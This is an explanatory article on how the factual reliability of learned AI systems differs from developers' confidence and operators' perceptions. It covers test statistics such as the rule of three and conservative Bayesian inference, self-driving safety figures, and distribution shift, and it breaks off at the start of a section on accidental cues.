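# Perceived and factual reliability of AI systems: how developers and operators form confidence in learned systems

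## Factual reliability, developers' confidence and operators' perception

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its makers wrote. Examples include image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots. The factual reliability of such a system is the rate at which it performs correctly across the situations that arise in use. Nobody observes this rate directly. Developers and testers estimate it by running the system on test cases and analysing the results, while the people who use the system form their own estimate from working with it and from what others tell them. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have each studied parts of this subject, often using different terms for the same things.

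An invented example shows how the figures can differ. A factory uses a learned system to inspect photographs of metal castings and mark each casting as sound or defective. The system is right 95% of the time on common kinds of casting and 60% of the time on unusual ones, such as those with an odd alloy or a rare shape. In the factory's real production, one casting in ten is unusual. Out of 1,000 castings, the system therefore gets 855 of the 900 common ones and 60 of the 100 unusual ones right, for a total of 915 and a factual reliability of 91.5%.

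The developers tested the aid on a collection of photographs in which only 2% of the castings were unusual, and it scored 94.3%. An operator whose shift happens to include no unusual castings sees it succeed 95% of the time. Later the company installs the aid unchanged at a second site that takes on odd jobs, where 40% of the castings are unusual and the factual reliability is 81%.

| Where the castings come from | Unusual castings | Correct verdicts |
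|---|---|---|
| The operator's shift | 0% | 95% |
| The developers' test set | 2% | 94.3% |
| Real production, first factory | 10% | 91.5% |
| Real production, second site | 40% | 81% |

Nobody here has made a mistake. The developers scored their test correctly, the operator counted properly, and the aid is identical in all four rows. The whole difference comes from how often unusual castings turn up. (Real counts would also scatter around these figures by chance.)

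The arithmetic is general. Divide the situations a system meets into kinds, write f for the share of situations that belong to a kind and s for the system's success rate on that kind, and the reliability R is the sum of frequency times success rate:

R = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

The list of frequencies is the scenario mix, which engineers call the operational profile. For the inspection aid, with u as the share of unusual castings, the formula shortens to R = 0.95 − 0.35u, so each ten-point increase in that share lowers reliability by 3.5 points. A test can measure the success rates, but the frequencies depend on where the system is used. A developer who knew both could weight the test's 95% and 60% by the factory's own mix and get 91.5% without taking more photographs. That requires a good estimate of the 60%, and a test set of 1,000 photographs with 2% unusual castings contains only 20 of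 them. It also requires someone to have thought of dividing castings this way.

Factual reliability is 91.5% at the first factory and 81% at the second. Developers' confidence is how reliable developers and testers are convinced the system is, given their tests and analyses. Here it is probably close to 94.3%, or lower if they know that their photographs included too few odd castings. Perceived reliability is an operator's estimate, at a given time, of how often the system is right. An operator is anyone who uses or supervises a system in service or acts on its output, including a doctor who reads a risk score off a screen. After that quiet shift, the factory operator's estimate may well be near 95%, but several errors in one morning could change it.

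### What a reliability figure has to come with

ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical specification that *Update Opacity* (2026) quotes, defines reliability as the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure" over a given period and in given conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it similarly, as continued correct operation over time in the conditions the system's makers expect. Under both definitions, "95% reliable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the system has to do, in what conditions and for how long.

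Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a "reliability triangle", in which a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the set of conditions the claim covers: the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system depends on, how far its surroundings may drift, and whether anyone is trying to fool it. Evidence means testing before release together with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it is no longer valid when those conditions change materially. In their view, average accuracy on benchmarks, the standard test collections on which developers compare systems, measures capability and does not amount to a reliability claim. The inspection aid's 94.3% is such an average. It becomes a true claim about reliability once somebody adds "for production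 with 2% unusual castings, where a failure is a wrong mark on a casting", but no real factory fits that description.

The definition of failure can change a measured error rate even more than the scenario mix does. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a visual inspection model that is right on 95% of images. Large items are photographed in up to 30 separate patches. If an error on any one patch makes the verdict on the whole item wrong, the chance of error on a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The same model is then right on 95% of images but only about 21% of these items. The calculation treats errors on different patches as independent, which is probably too harsh, since patches of one item share lighting and surface finish and their errors will tend to cluster. If they clustered completely,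 the error rate per item would fall to 5%.

How to define failure is more contentious for systems that generate text or plans. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if it was reached through invalid reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system without enough support for a conclusion abstains or hands the case to a person. A tester who marks only final answers would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure. For some outputs, failure is hard to define at all. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, gives the example of military plans, which may fail despite being the best available or work despite resting on a spurious correlation. Nobody could count the s in the formula for outputs like these.

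*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) defines reliability without reference to a true rate, as a capacity that a system has demonstrated through its previous performance on a task. This is practical, since past performance is all that anybody can measure. But under this definition, the operator's 95% and the developers' 94.3% are both "the reliability" of the same unchanged system, and there is no term for the rate that both are trying to estimate.

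### What is different about a learned system

Most of this would also apply to a conventional machine such as a pump, but learned systems differ in what their developers can check before use. An ordinary inspection program might contain the rule that any casting with a crack longer than two millimetres is defective. Ordinary software still fails, but an engineer can read the code, compare that rule with the written specification, and notice a missing case before the program has run once.

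Stadelmann and colleagues explain that engineers turn to machine learning where they cannot describe the intended behaviour by a set of rules. These engineers therefore lack a complete specification, and use a collection of examples with known answers instead. If somebody could write down what a defective casting looks like in every possible photograph, there would be little reason to train a system. The finished system also contains no rules to inspect. Pan and colleagues contrast this with older expert systems, whose chains of reasoning consisted of explicit rules that a person could go through one at a time.

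A trained system is more like a fitted curve. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters until the system's outputs come close to the known answers. Where training examples are plentiful, the curve usually follows the real relation well. In the gaps between them it may be far off, yet the system still returns an answer, often with no sign that it is a guess. Developers cannot calculate a particular model's accuracy from theory in advance, so they measure it on examples held back from training, called the test set, and extrapolate on the assumption that later cases will resemble the training data. Their confidence therefore depends on testing far more than it would with a program they could read.

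### Perceived reliability, trust and reliance

Perceived reliability is a belief about a frequency, which an operator can state as a percentage. Trust is broader. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) summarises Madsen and Gregor's scheme, which divides trust in automation into perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. Faith and attachment are not estimates of anything. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) describe trust as subjective and reliability as an objective matter of probability.

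Experiments show that operators' trust can diverge from a system's factual reliability. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes studies in which operators came to trust an unreliable pump or a low-competence unmanned ground vehicle, as long as it behaved consistently. Perhaps they had learned its faults well enough to work around them. In another study in the survey, a flight aid's reliability affected task outcomes but had no measurable effect on pilots' reported trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how often they think the system is right.

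Reliance means acting on a system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A person may also trust a system to some degree and not rely on it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 finding by Lee and Moray that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An inspector might correctly put the aid's reliability at 95% and still ignore it, convinced that the human eye manages 98%. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the right advice and rejects the wrong advice. By that standard, an operator who accepts every verdict of the aid does badly, even though 91.5% of the verdicts are right, because the operator is not distinguishing right verdicts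 from wrong ones.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between actual trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and perceived trustworthiness, which is the user's assessment of that property (*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, 2024). In a model by Schlicker and colleagues, summarised in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), users cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly and infer it from cues. Their accuracy depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether they detect and use them. Cues include the system's outputs and the look of its interface, which may have little to do with quality. The operator on the quiet shift had relevant cues and used them well, but the cues were unrepresentative. Perceived reliability is narrower than perceived trustworthiness because it concerns only how often the system is right, while trustworthiness also covers privacy and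 accountability, among other things. Visser and colleagues note that trust can rise or fall during use, and that trust in a single decision differs from trust in a type of system or in AI generally, so it matters when a researcher asks and about what. The same is true of perceived reliability. An operator's estimate from March describes the system as the operator knew it then, and both the system and the scenario mix may have changed since.

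No single author seems to have originated the contrast between how reliable developers believe a system is and how reliable operators perceive it to be. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) and McBride and Morgan (2010) covered part of it when they defined appropriate trust as the alignment of perceived with actual performance. The nearest recent statement is in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a ten-item questionnaire for users of language models. It calls a system's measured factuality and its perceived reliability "distinct quantities" and adds that only the first has a standard measurement. These sources each compare two terms, but the inspection aid needed a third, the developers' confidence. Whether developers have judged a system's actual performance correctly is often in question outside the laboratory, but not in experiments where the experimenter fixes the error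 rate in advance.

### Which cases should count

Philosophers also ask what justifies a person in believing a computer's output. Nobody can check every step inside a large simulation or a neural network, so the justification cannot depend on having done so. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan M. Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an answer for computer simulations called computational reliabilism. It adapts process reliabilism, the theory associated with Alvin Goldman that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On the computational version, a person's belief in a result is justified if a reliable computational process produced the result and the person has reasons for calling that process reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses,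 and expert knowledge.

Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* applies the theory to learned systems and regroups the reasons into three kinds of indicators. The first kind concerns the technical robustness of the algorithm, including how its makers gathered and handled the data. The second concerns how well its use fits into scientific practice, and the third concerns the debate through which communities come to accept a system and its results. Durán grants that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that all remain open to correction. From an engineering perspective, this is a fair list of what developers base their confidence on.

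Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not justify believing a classifier's output. In a notorious 2016 study, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán reads as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, so the first result did not come from an ability to fit any labels at all. For Durán, this justifies believing that the procedure ran correctly, but not that someone is a criminal because of their face. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, even though it was wrong about how the planets move. This position is somewhat at odds with Durán's theory, which he calls frequentist, since a strict reliabilist would have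 to accept a method that really was right 95% of the time across everyone it was used on. Durán avoids this conclusion by counting only outputs with scientific value as successes, which amounts to a stricter definition of failure in the reliability triangle.

A success rate also depends on which cases are counted. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues for counting a small range. In the paper's example, a user who cannot see a picture finds out from a learned system that it contains a dog. The developers report accuracy above 90% on held-out images. But if every possible input counts, practically every learned system is unreliable, because a great many possible images are nonsense, such as pure static, and changing a few pixels can change the answer. Realistic photographs also cause errors. In an experiment that Buijsman cites, a recogniser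 that was perfect on vehicles in their typical positions got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Buijsman holds that people still clearly get justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use, and concludes that what justifies these beliefs must be reliability over cases close to the one at hand.

Buijsman limits which cases count toward a system's reliability by what the system reports and by the input it receives. If it reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer or a hammer is present, so both false alarms and misses count. Among these, only inputs sufficiently similar to the actual one matter, and they must be plausible variations of it (a face may be broader or narrower, but it may not have a third eye). Software that classified faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% accurate for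 the group with the lowest accuracy. On Buijsman's account, a user can therefore be justified in believing the software's classification of one photograph but not of another.

Buijsman considers defining reliability in terms of "normal circumstances" but finds no good way to determine what is normal. The training data may leave out normal cases. The designers' intentions may be too ambitious or too modest, as with the language model GPT-3, which handled more tasks than its designers had foreseen.

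If the range can be very small, a bad method can count as reliable. Someone who adds numbers instead of multiplying them will get 2 × 2 right, so the method is perfectly reliable if the range includes only that problem. In response to this example from Jack Lyons, Buijsman requires that the range have a minimum size and be set by similarity, regardless of where the method succeeds. A rival proposal keeps the full range but describes the process more narrowly, for example as "believing this system about upright vehicles". Buijsman objects that the user always does the same thing, believing the screen, and that dividing the process by everything that affects accuracy would eventually leave one process with only true answers and another with only false ones.

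Luck is harder to deal with. Henderson and Horgan imagine a district full of fake barns where, by coincidence, every yellow building is a real barn. A newcomer who has seen one yellow barn and now takes every yellow building for a barn will always be right in that district, but is hardly justified. Buijsman accepts this and adds that the reliability must be non-accidental, which for a learned system means roughly that training fitted it to cases of that sort. Buijsman leaves a proper account of "non-accidental" and the width of the range for later work, and without them the proposal cannot settle a disputed case.

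For the inspection aid, a small range gives about 95% for a common casting and 60% for an unusual one, and 91.5% appears nowhere. This is less of a conflict with the engineers than it seems. Buijsman's local figures are the success rates in the formula, and the frequencies are what the similarity measure leaves out. A manager who is deciding whether to buy the aid needs the average over the factory's own mix. An inspector with a strange casting on the bench needs the 60%, and needs to recognise that the casting is strange. A score by Wong and colleagues, which Buijsman reports, connects the two views:

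T = ∫∫ P(x, y) Q(x, y) dx dy

P is the probability of meeting input x with output y, and Q rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. If Q is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, T is the reliability formula for infinitely many kinds of situation. Integrating only over the outputs "hammer", and dividing by how often they occur, gives the system's reliability when it reports a hammer.

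Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the approaches above assess only the machine, although a person also has to form a belief from its output. They distinguish "computer reliability", the rate of correct outputs, from "human-computer reliability", the rate at which a particular kind of user ends up with true beliefs. For example, a robot's display might read "door, 100%". A novice may be certain that there is a door ahead, while someone who knows the recogniser's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. In the rescue robot project they worked with, a radiation map covers only solid sources, and a police officer who does not know this could misjudge a contaminated laboratory.

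Schmidt and Blatt add that no fixed rate makes a process reliable, because the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. Most users cannot judge for themselves whether a system meets the threshold, so Schmidt and Blatt would have certifiers judge this. The certifiers would examine the system together with its users, and the developers would give them a list of the main design choices and the problems they foresaw.

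Engineers have reached a similar view. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed. Pfaff goes further and says commanders should ask whether the whole system of people and machines suits the mission, given where and when they plan to carry it out.

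The machine's own rate still matters when people are counted in, and Schmidt and Blatt say that the combined rate largely depends on it. But the two rates can differ considerably. Suppose an operator at the first factory recognises unusual castings, checks them again and corrects half of the aid's errors on them without changing any correct verdicts. The operator and aid together are then right 93.5% of the time, while the aid alone is still right 91.5% of the time. If a new employee takes over and accepts whatever the screen shows, the combined rate falls to 91.5% and the aid's own rate stays the same.

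## How much confidence successful tests can support

The inspection aid makes mistakes often enough for a modest test to measure them. If the first factory tried it on 1,000 castings drawn at random from its own production, the score would usually be within two percentage points of the true 91.5%. Testing is much less informative when failures must be very rare. Most tests then end without any failure, and the testers have to work out how much confidence that result supports.

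Tests support the most confidence when testers draw them at random from the true mix of scenarios, recognise every failure, and test a system that does not change.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean tests leave plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

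(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.3%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million such tests. One failure in the thousand tests raises the upper bound to 0.47%, and a second raises it to 0.63%.

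*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% in such a claim means that if the true failure rate were above the ceiling, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the ceiling. That conclusion requires Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution describing how likely each failure rate seemed before testing and updates it using the results.

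For pass-or-fail tests the convenient prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Each failure adds one to a and each success adds one to b. With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, so every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After n clean tests the density becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over it gives the chance that the next m tests will also be clean:

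(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean tests, the next one will succeed with probability 1,001/1,002. But after n clean tests, the chance that the next n all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which for 1,000 tests is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. A factory that uses the system 1,000 times a day and has just had a perfect first day therefore has only about an even chance of a perfect second day. It can have 95% confidence in a clean run only for the next 52 uses.

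This result depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), which statisticians often use as another way to represent ignorance, puts the chance of a second thousand tests without a failure at about 71%. The difference is noticeable but small compared with the gap between the reliability that tests can show and the reliability that some systems need.

### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument for continuously running software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. With a prior that represents ignorance, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t, which is again one half when t equals t₀. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Testers would have to watch 10⁹ hours of faultless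 operation, which is over 100,000 years, to have even odds that the program would survive another 10⁹ hours. Even this requirement leaves a chance of about one in ten that such a failure happens somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by asking how long a test must run before one failure appears. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would need to run for more than a million years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 114 years, and cost seldom allows more than ten. Both arguments treat the software as a black box, so they apply equally to a learned system.

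Developers usually fix a program when it fails, and a reliability growth model extrapolates from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and each later repair removes a smaller share of what remains. In a command and control system they examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

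Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real operation.

Regulators have sometimes responded by expecting less of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and running that many is laborious but possible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate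 ultra-high reliability.

### Self-driving mileage

The same arithmetic reached a much wider audience when it was applied to self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. When Zhao and colleagues revisited the estimate in 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles.

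Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. This match does not establish anything about deaths, because RAND's figure assumes that none occur. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also does not separate fatal crashes from those that cause serious injuries.

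The evidence on injuries is far stronger because injuries are much more common. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so less than a million miles without an injury crash would have been enough to show a lower rate. Over its 271 million miles, the company reports 0.67 per million, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death are 95% rarer, with roughly 3 where the benchmark predicts 58, and that gap is too wide to be due to chance. In 2025, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, had already found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

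The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo reports no serious crashes at all in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists each as a 100% reduction. The rule of three shows how differently those three zeros should count:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human benchmark, serious crashes per million miles | Highest rate that zero crashes leave plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
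| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles the cars are clearly better than the benchmark. In Austin they only just clear it, and in Atlanta the record so far is compatible with cars that are worse than human drivers at avoiding serious crashes. (The good results elsewhere make this unlikely, but that is an inference from other cities.)

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so independent work matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The researchers used 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer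 Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample.

San Francisco is the puzzling case, since Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and define failure differently. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgments about which crashes count as police-reportable may have distorted the lower one. The human benchmark in Waymo's injury comparison is also uncertain. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the benchmark to account for them. If Waymo simply divides the benchmark by 0.68, the reduction without this adjustment would be about 74% instead of 82%. That is still large, and no plausible correction would reverse the result.

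All of this evidence comes from one company's cars in a few cities. Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets but not freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The mileage supports a claim about injuries on such streets, but it is very weak evidence of how the same cars would perform on a rural road in snow.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

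Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it, but they can seldom justify a complete prior distribution. An engineer may be 80% sure that a system meets its target but have no opinion about the shape of the distribution. Software packages require a complete distribution anyway, and when the data contain few or no failures, its arbitrary details can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by considering every prior consistent with what the assessors will commit to and reporting the result under the least favourable one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out an early version of the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), and Zhao and colleagues extended it to cars, where some failures are bound to occur.

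Suppose a learned system stops a factory press when it detects a hand underneath. The makers aimed for at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the assessors are 80% sure that the system meets that target. The claim to be supported is weaker, at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The system then passes 1,000 tests.

What matters is where the other 20% of belief lies. If it lay on a failure rate of one in ten, the 1,000 tests would almost certainly have exposed such a system, and the assessors could now be practically certain of their claim. But they never said that. The least favourable prior places the 20% just above one in 1,000, where a bad system has the best chance of slipping through, and the 80% exactly at one in 10,000, the worst rate that still meets the target. Write θ for the prior confidence, g for the target rate and b for the claimed bound. The confidence after n clean tests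 is then at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

A system exactly on target passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.905, and one just outside the claim passes them with probability 0.368. The result is 0.8 × 0.905 divided by (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368), or about 91%. To reach 95%, the assessors need more tests, and how many depends heavily on the confidence they started with:

| Prior confidence that the system meets its target | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
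|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The rule of three, which uses no prior, requires about 3,000 successful tests. Conservative inference therefore requires fewer tests than the rule of three when assessors begin at least 56% sure, and more when they are less sure. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. By RAND's estimate, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Assessors who begin 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers need 69 million miles to make the same claim, while those who begin only 10% sure need 476 million.

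Under this method, a single failure greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the same 90% belief requires about 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. The requirement rises because a death changes which prior is least favourable. Under the new one, a car that meets its target is almost incapable of killing anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. Whether this is prudent or excessive depends on how firmly the assessors can rule out such a prior, and they can reduce the required mileage by committing to more assumptions about the prior.

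If the assessors have committed only to a belief about the target, the method cannot support a claim that the system is better than the target, however many tests the system passes, because the least favourable prior assigns no probability to that possibility. The prior that is least favourable for one question, such as confidence in a bound, may be too generous for another, such as the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for a different question produces overly optimistic results.

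### Evidence from before the test

Engineers' natural reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that assessors should also consider what they knew about the system before testing it. A careful team built it with methods that have worked before, and perhaps an earlier version has run for years.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that assessors should use evidence from outside the test, but doubt that it can justify much confidence. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours of faultless operation and concludes that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test began, so the test added four percentage points.

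A good development process can justify only part of such a belief. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessors knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system misses its target, which is too high for near-certainty. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that similarity. It further assumes that somebody has established that the ten earlier systems were ultra-reliable, which would have taken the same impossibly long observation.

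The reply is even harder to make for learned systems, because engineers cannot yet prove that the learned part of a car's software is correctly designed. Zhao and colleagues point mainly to simpler safety subsystems around the learned part as a possible source of a 90% prior. Engineers could build such a subsystem, for example one that brings the car to a safe stop, without machine learning and verify it by conventional means. This is a reasonable source of confidence, but only for failures that the subsystem can catch.

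How much an earlier version's record helps depends on how sure the assessors are that the new version is no worse. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles that its assessors needed, and the company releases version B. If the assessors are certain that B is no worse than A, they can count A's miles as B's, and B needs no new ones. If they are 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that B can need more miles than A did because A's assessment rested on 90% confidence in the engineering target, whereas for B the assessors have stated only how confident they are that it is no worse than A. If they also have direct grounds for believing that B meets the target, they should include them. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a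 new city.

A company can also limit how much depends on the early evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a scheme by Bishop and others called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys in stages and uses each period of safe operation to tighten its conservative predictions for the next. The public still bears some risk in the first stage, when there is the least evidence.

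### Assumptions behind the figures

Every number above is valid only if the tests represent real use. A thousand tests without a failure on common castings set no upper limit on the failure rate for unusual ones, and test sets for learned systems often differ from real use in ways their makers have not noticed.

The tests must also be independent. If a tester takes 20 photographs of each of 50 castings, and the aid gets either all 20 right or all 20 wrong, then 1,000 clean results count as only 50 tests, and the ceiling is about 6% rather than 0.3%. Field data show clustering too. Pan and colleagues analysed the occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Independent events at a steadily changing rate would give a dispersion of about 1, but the dispersion was 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. After Pan and colleagues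 allowed for the extra scatter, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement over the period from no change.

A clean record is weaker evidence if the testers miss failures. If they notice only half of them, the ceiling on the failure rate after 1,000 apparently clean tests is 0.6%. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. When a safety monitor makes a car brake, the correct answer may not be observable, because nobody can see whether the car would have crashed. Salako and Muhammad note that analysts have to reconstruct the missing outcome by simulation, and they acknowledge that their own calculations do not allow for mistakes in that reconstruction. They also show that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when they try to be cautious, if the failure log does not separate false alarms from missed dangers.

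Finally, the system must stay the same, but Zhao and colleagues observe that developers of self-driving cars typically update the software while the miles accumulate. Anyone who counts a fleet's whole mileage as evidence for the current version assumes that later versions are no worse than earlier ones.

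## Why test results for a learned system do not cover every scenario

The rule of three and similar bounds hold only for the kinds of situation from which testers drew their tests, and there are too many situations to test them all. Suppose the situations a self-driving car can meet differ in just thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether a cyclist is ahead. These make 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and testing each once at one test per second would take 34 years. With forty conditions it would take nearly 35,000 years. Real conditions are also rarely yes-or-no, since rain can fall at any rate and the sun can stand at any angle.

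Engineers who test ordinary software can partly get around this problem with combinatorial testing. They choose a small set of tests that covers all four on/off combinations of every pair of conditions. For thirty conditions, eight tests are enough. These tests catch any failure that depends on one or two conditions, such as a program that crashes only when the printer is offline and the page is in landscape format, but they can miss a failure that needs five conditions at once. Covering every combination of the thirty conditions would take about 1.07 billion tests, and anyone who runs fewer is assuming that the untested combinations behave like the tested ones.

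With ordinary software, an engineer can often justify this assumption from the code. If a program never reads the clock, a test it passes in the morning is also valid for the evening. A learned vision system has no explicit rules to read, so a shadow that no tester would have listed as a condition may affect its output.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) collects examples of such sensitivity from the vision systems of the time. Snow over part of a lane marking or a branch in front of a traffic sign could make them fail. In one experiment, four black and white stickers caused the software to misread a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Cummings called this brittleness and doubted that the usual remedy, collecting more examples of each troublesome condition, would be enough, because every new sensor or set of conditions would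 require more examples. That doubt now looks too pessimistic for driving, given Waymo's injury record on the streets where it operates. But a good record on those streets does not show which small changes would matter elsewhere.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a test and those in use. In the mildest form, only how often each kind of situation occurs differs. Developers who know the success rate for each kind can then recalculate the average, as with the inspection aid's unusual castings.

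Recalculating test results does not help when a new kind of situation appears, because nobody has measured a success rate for it. It also does not help when an input stays the same but its meaning changes. If a hospital starts ordering a certain blood test for every patient, an order for that test no longer shows that a doctor is worried, and a system that learned to treat the order as a sign of worry will make mistakes. Testers can detect this only with data collected after the change. The usual test set is a random part of the data collected for training, so it does not reflect the change.

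### Accidental cues and the Epic sepsis model

A test set of this kind also often fails to expose accidental cues, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the data. A system that relies on such a cue will score well, because the test examples come from the same collection as the training data and contain the same cue.

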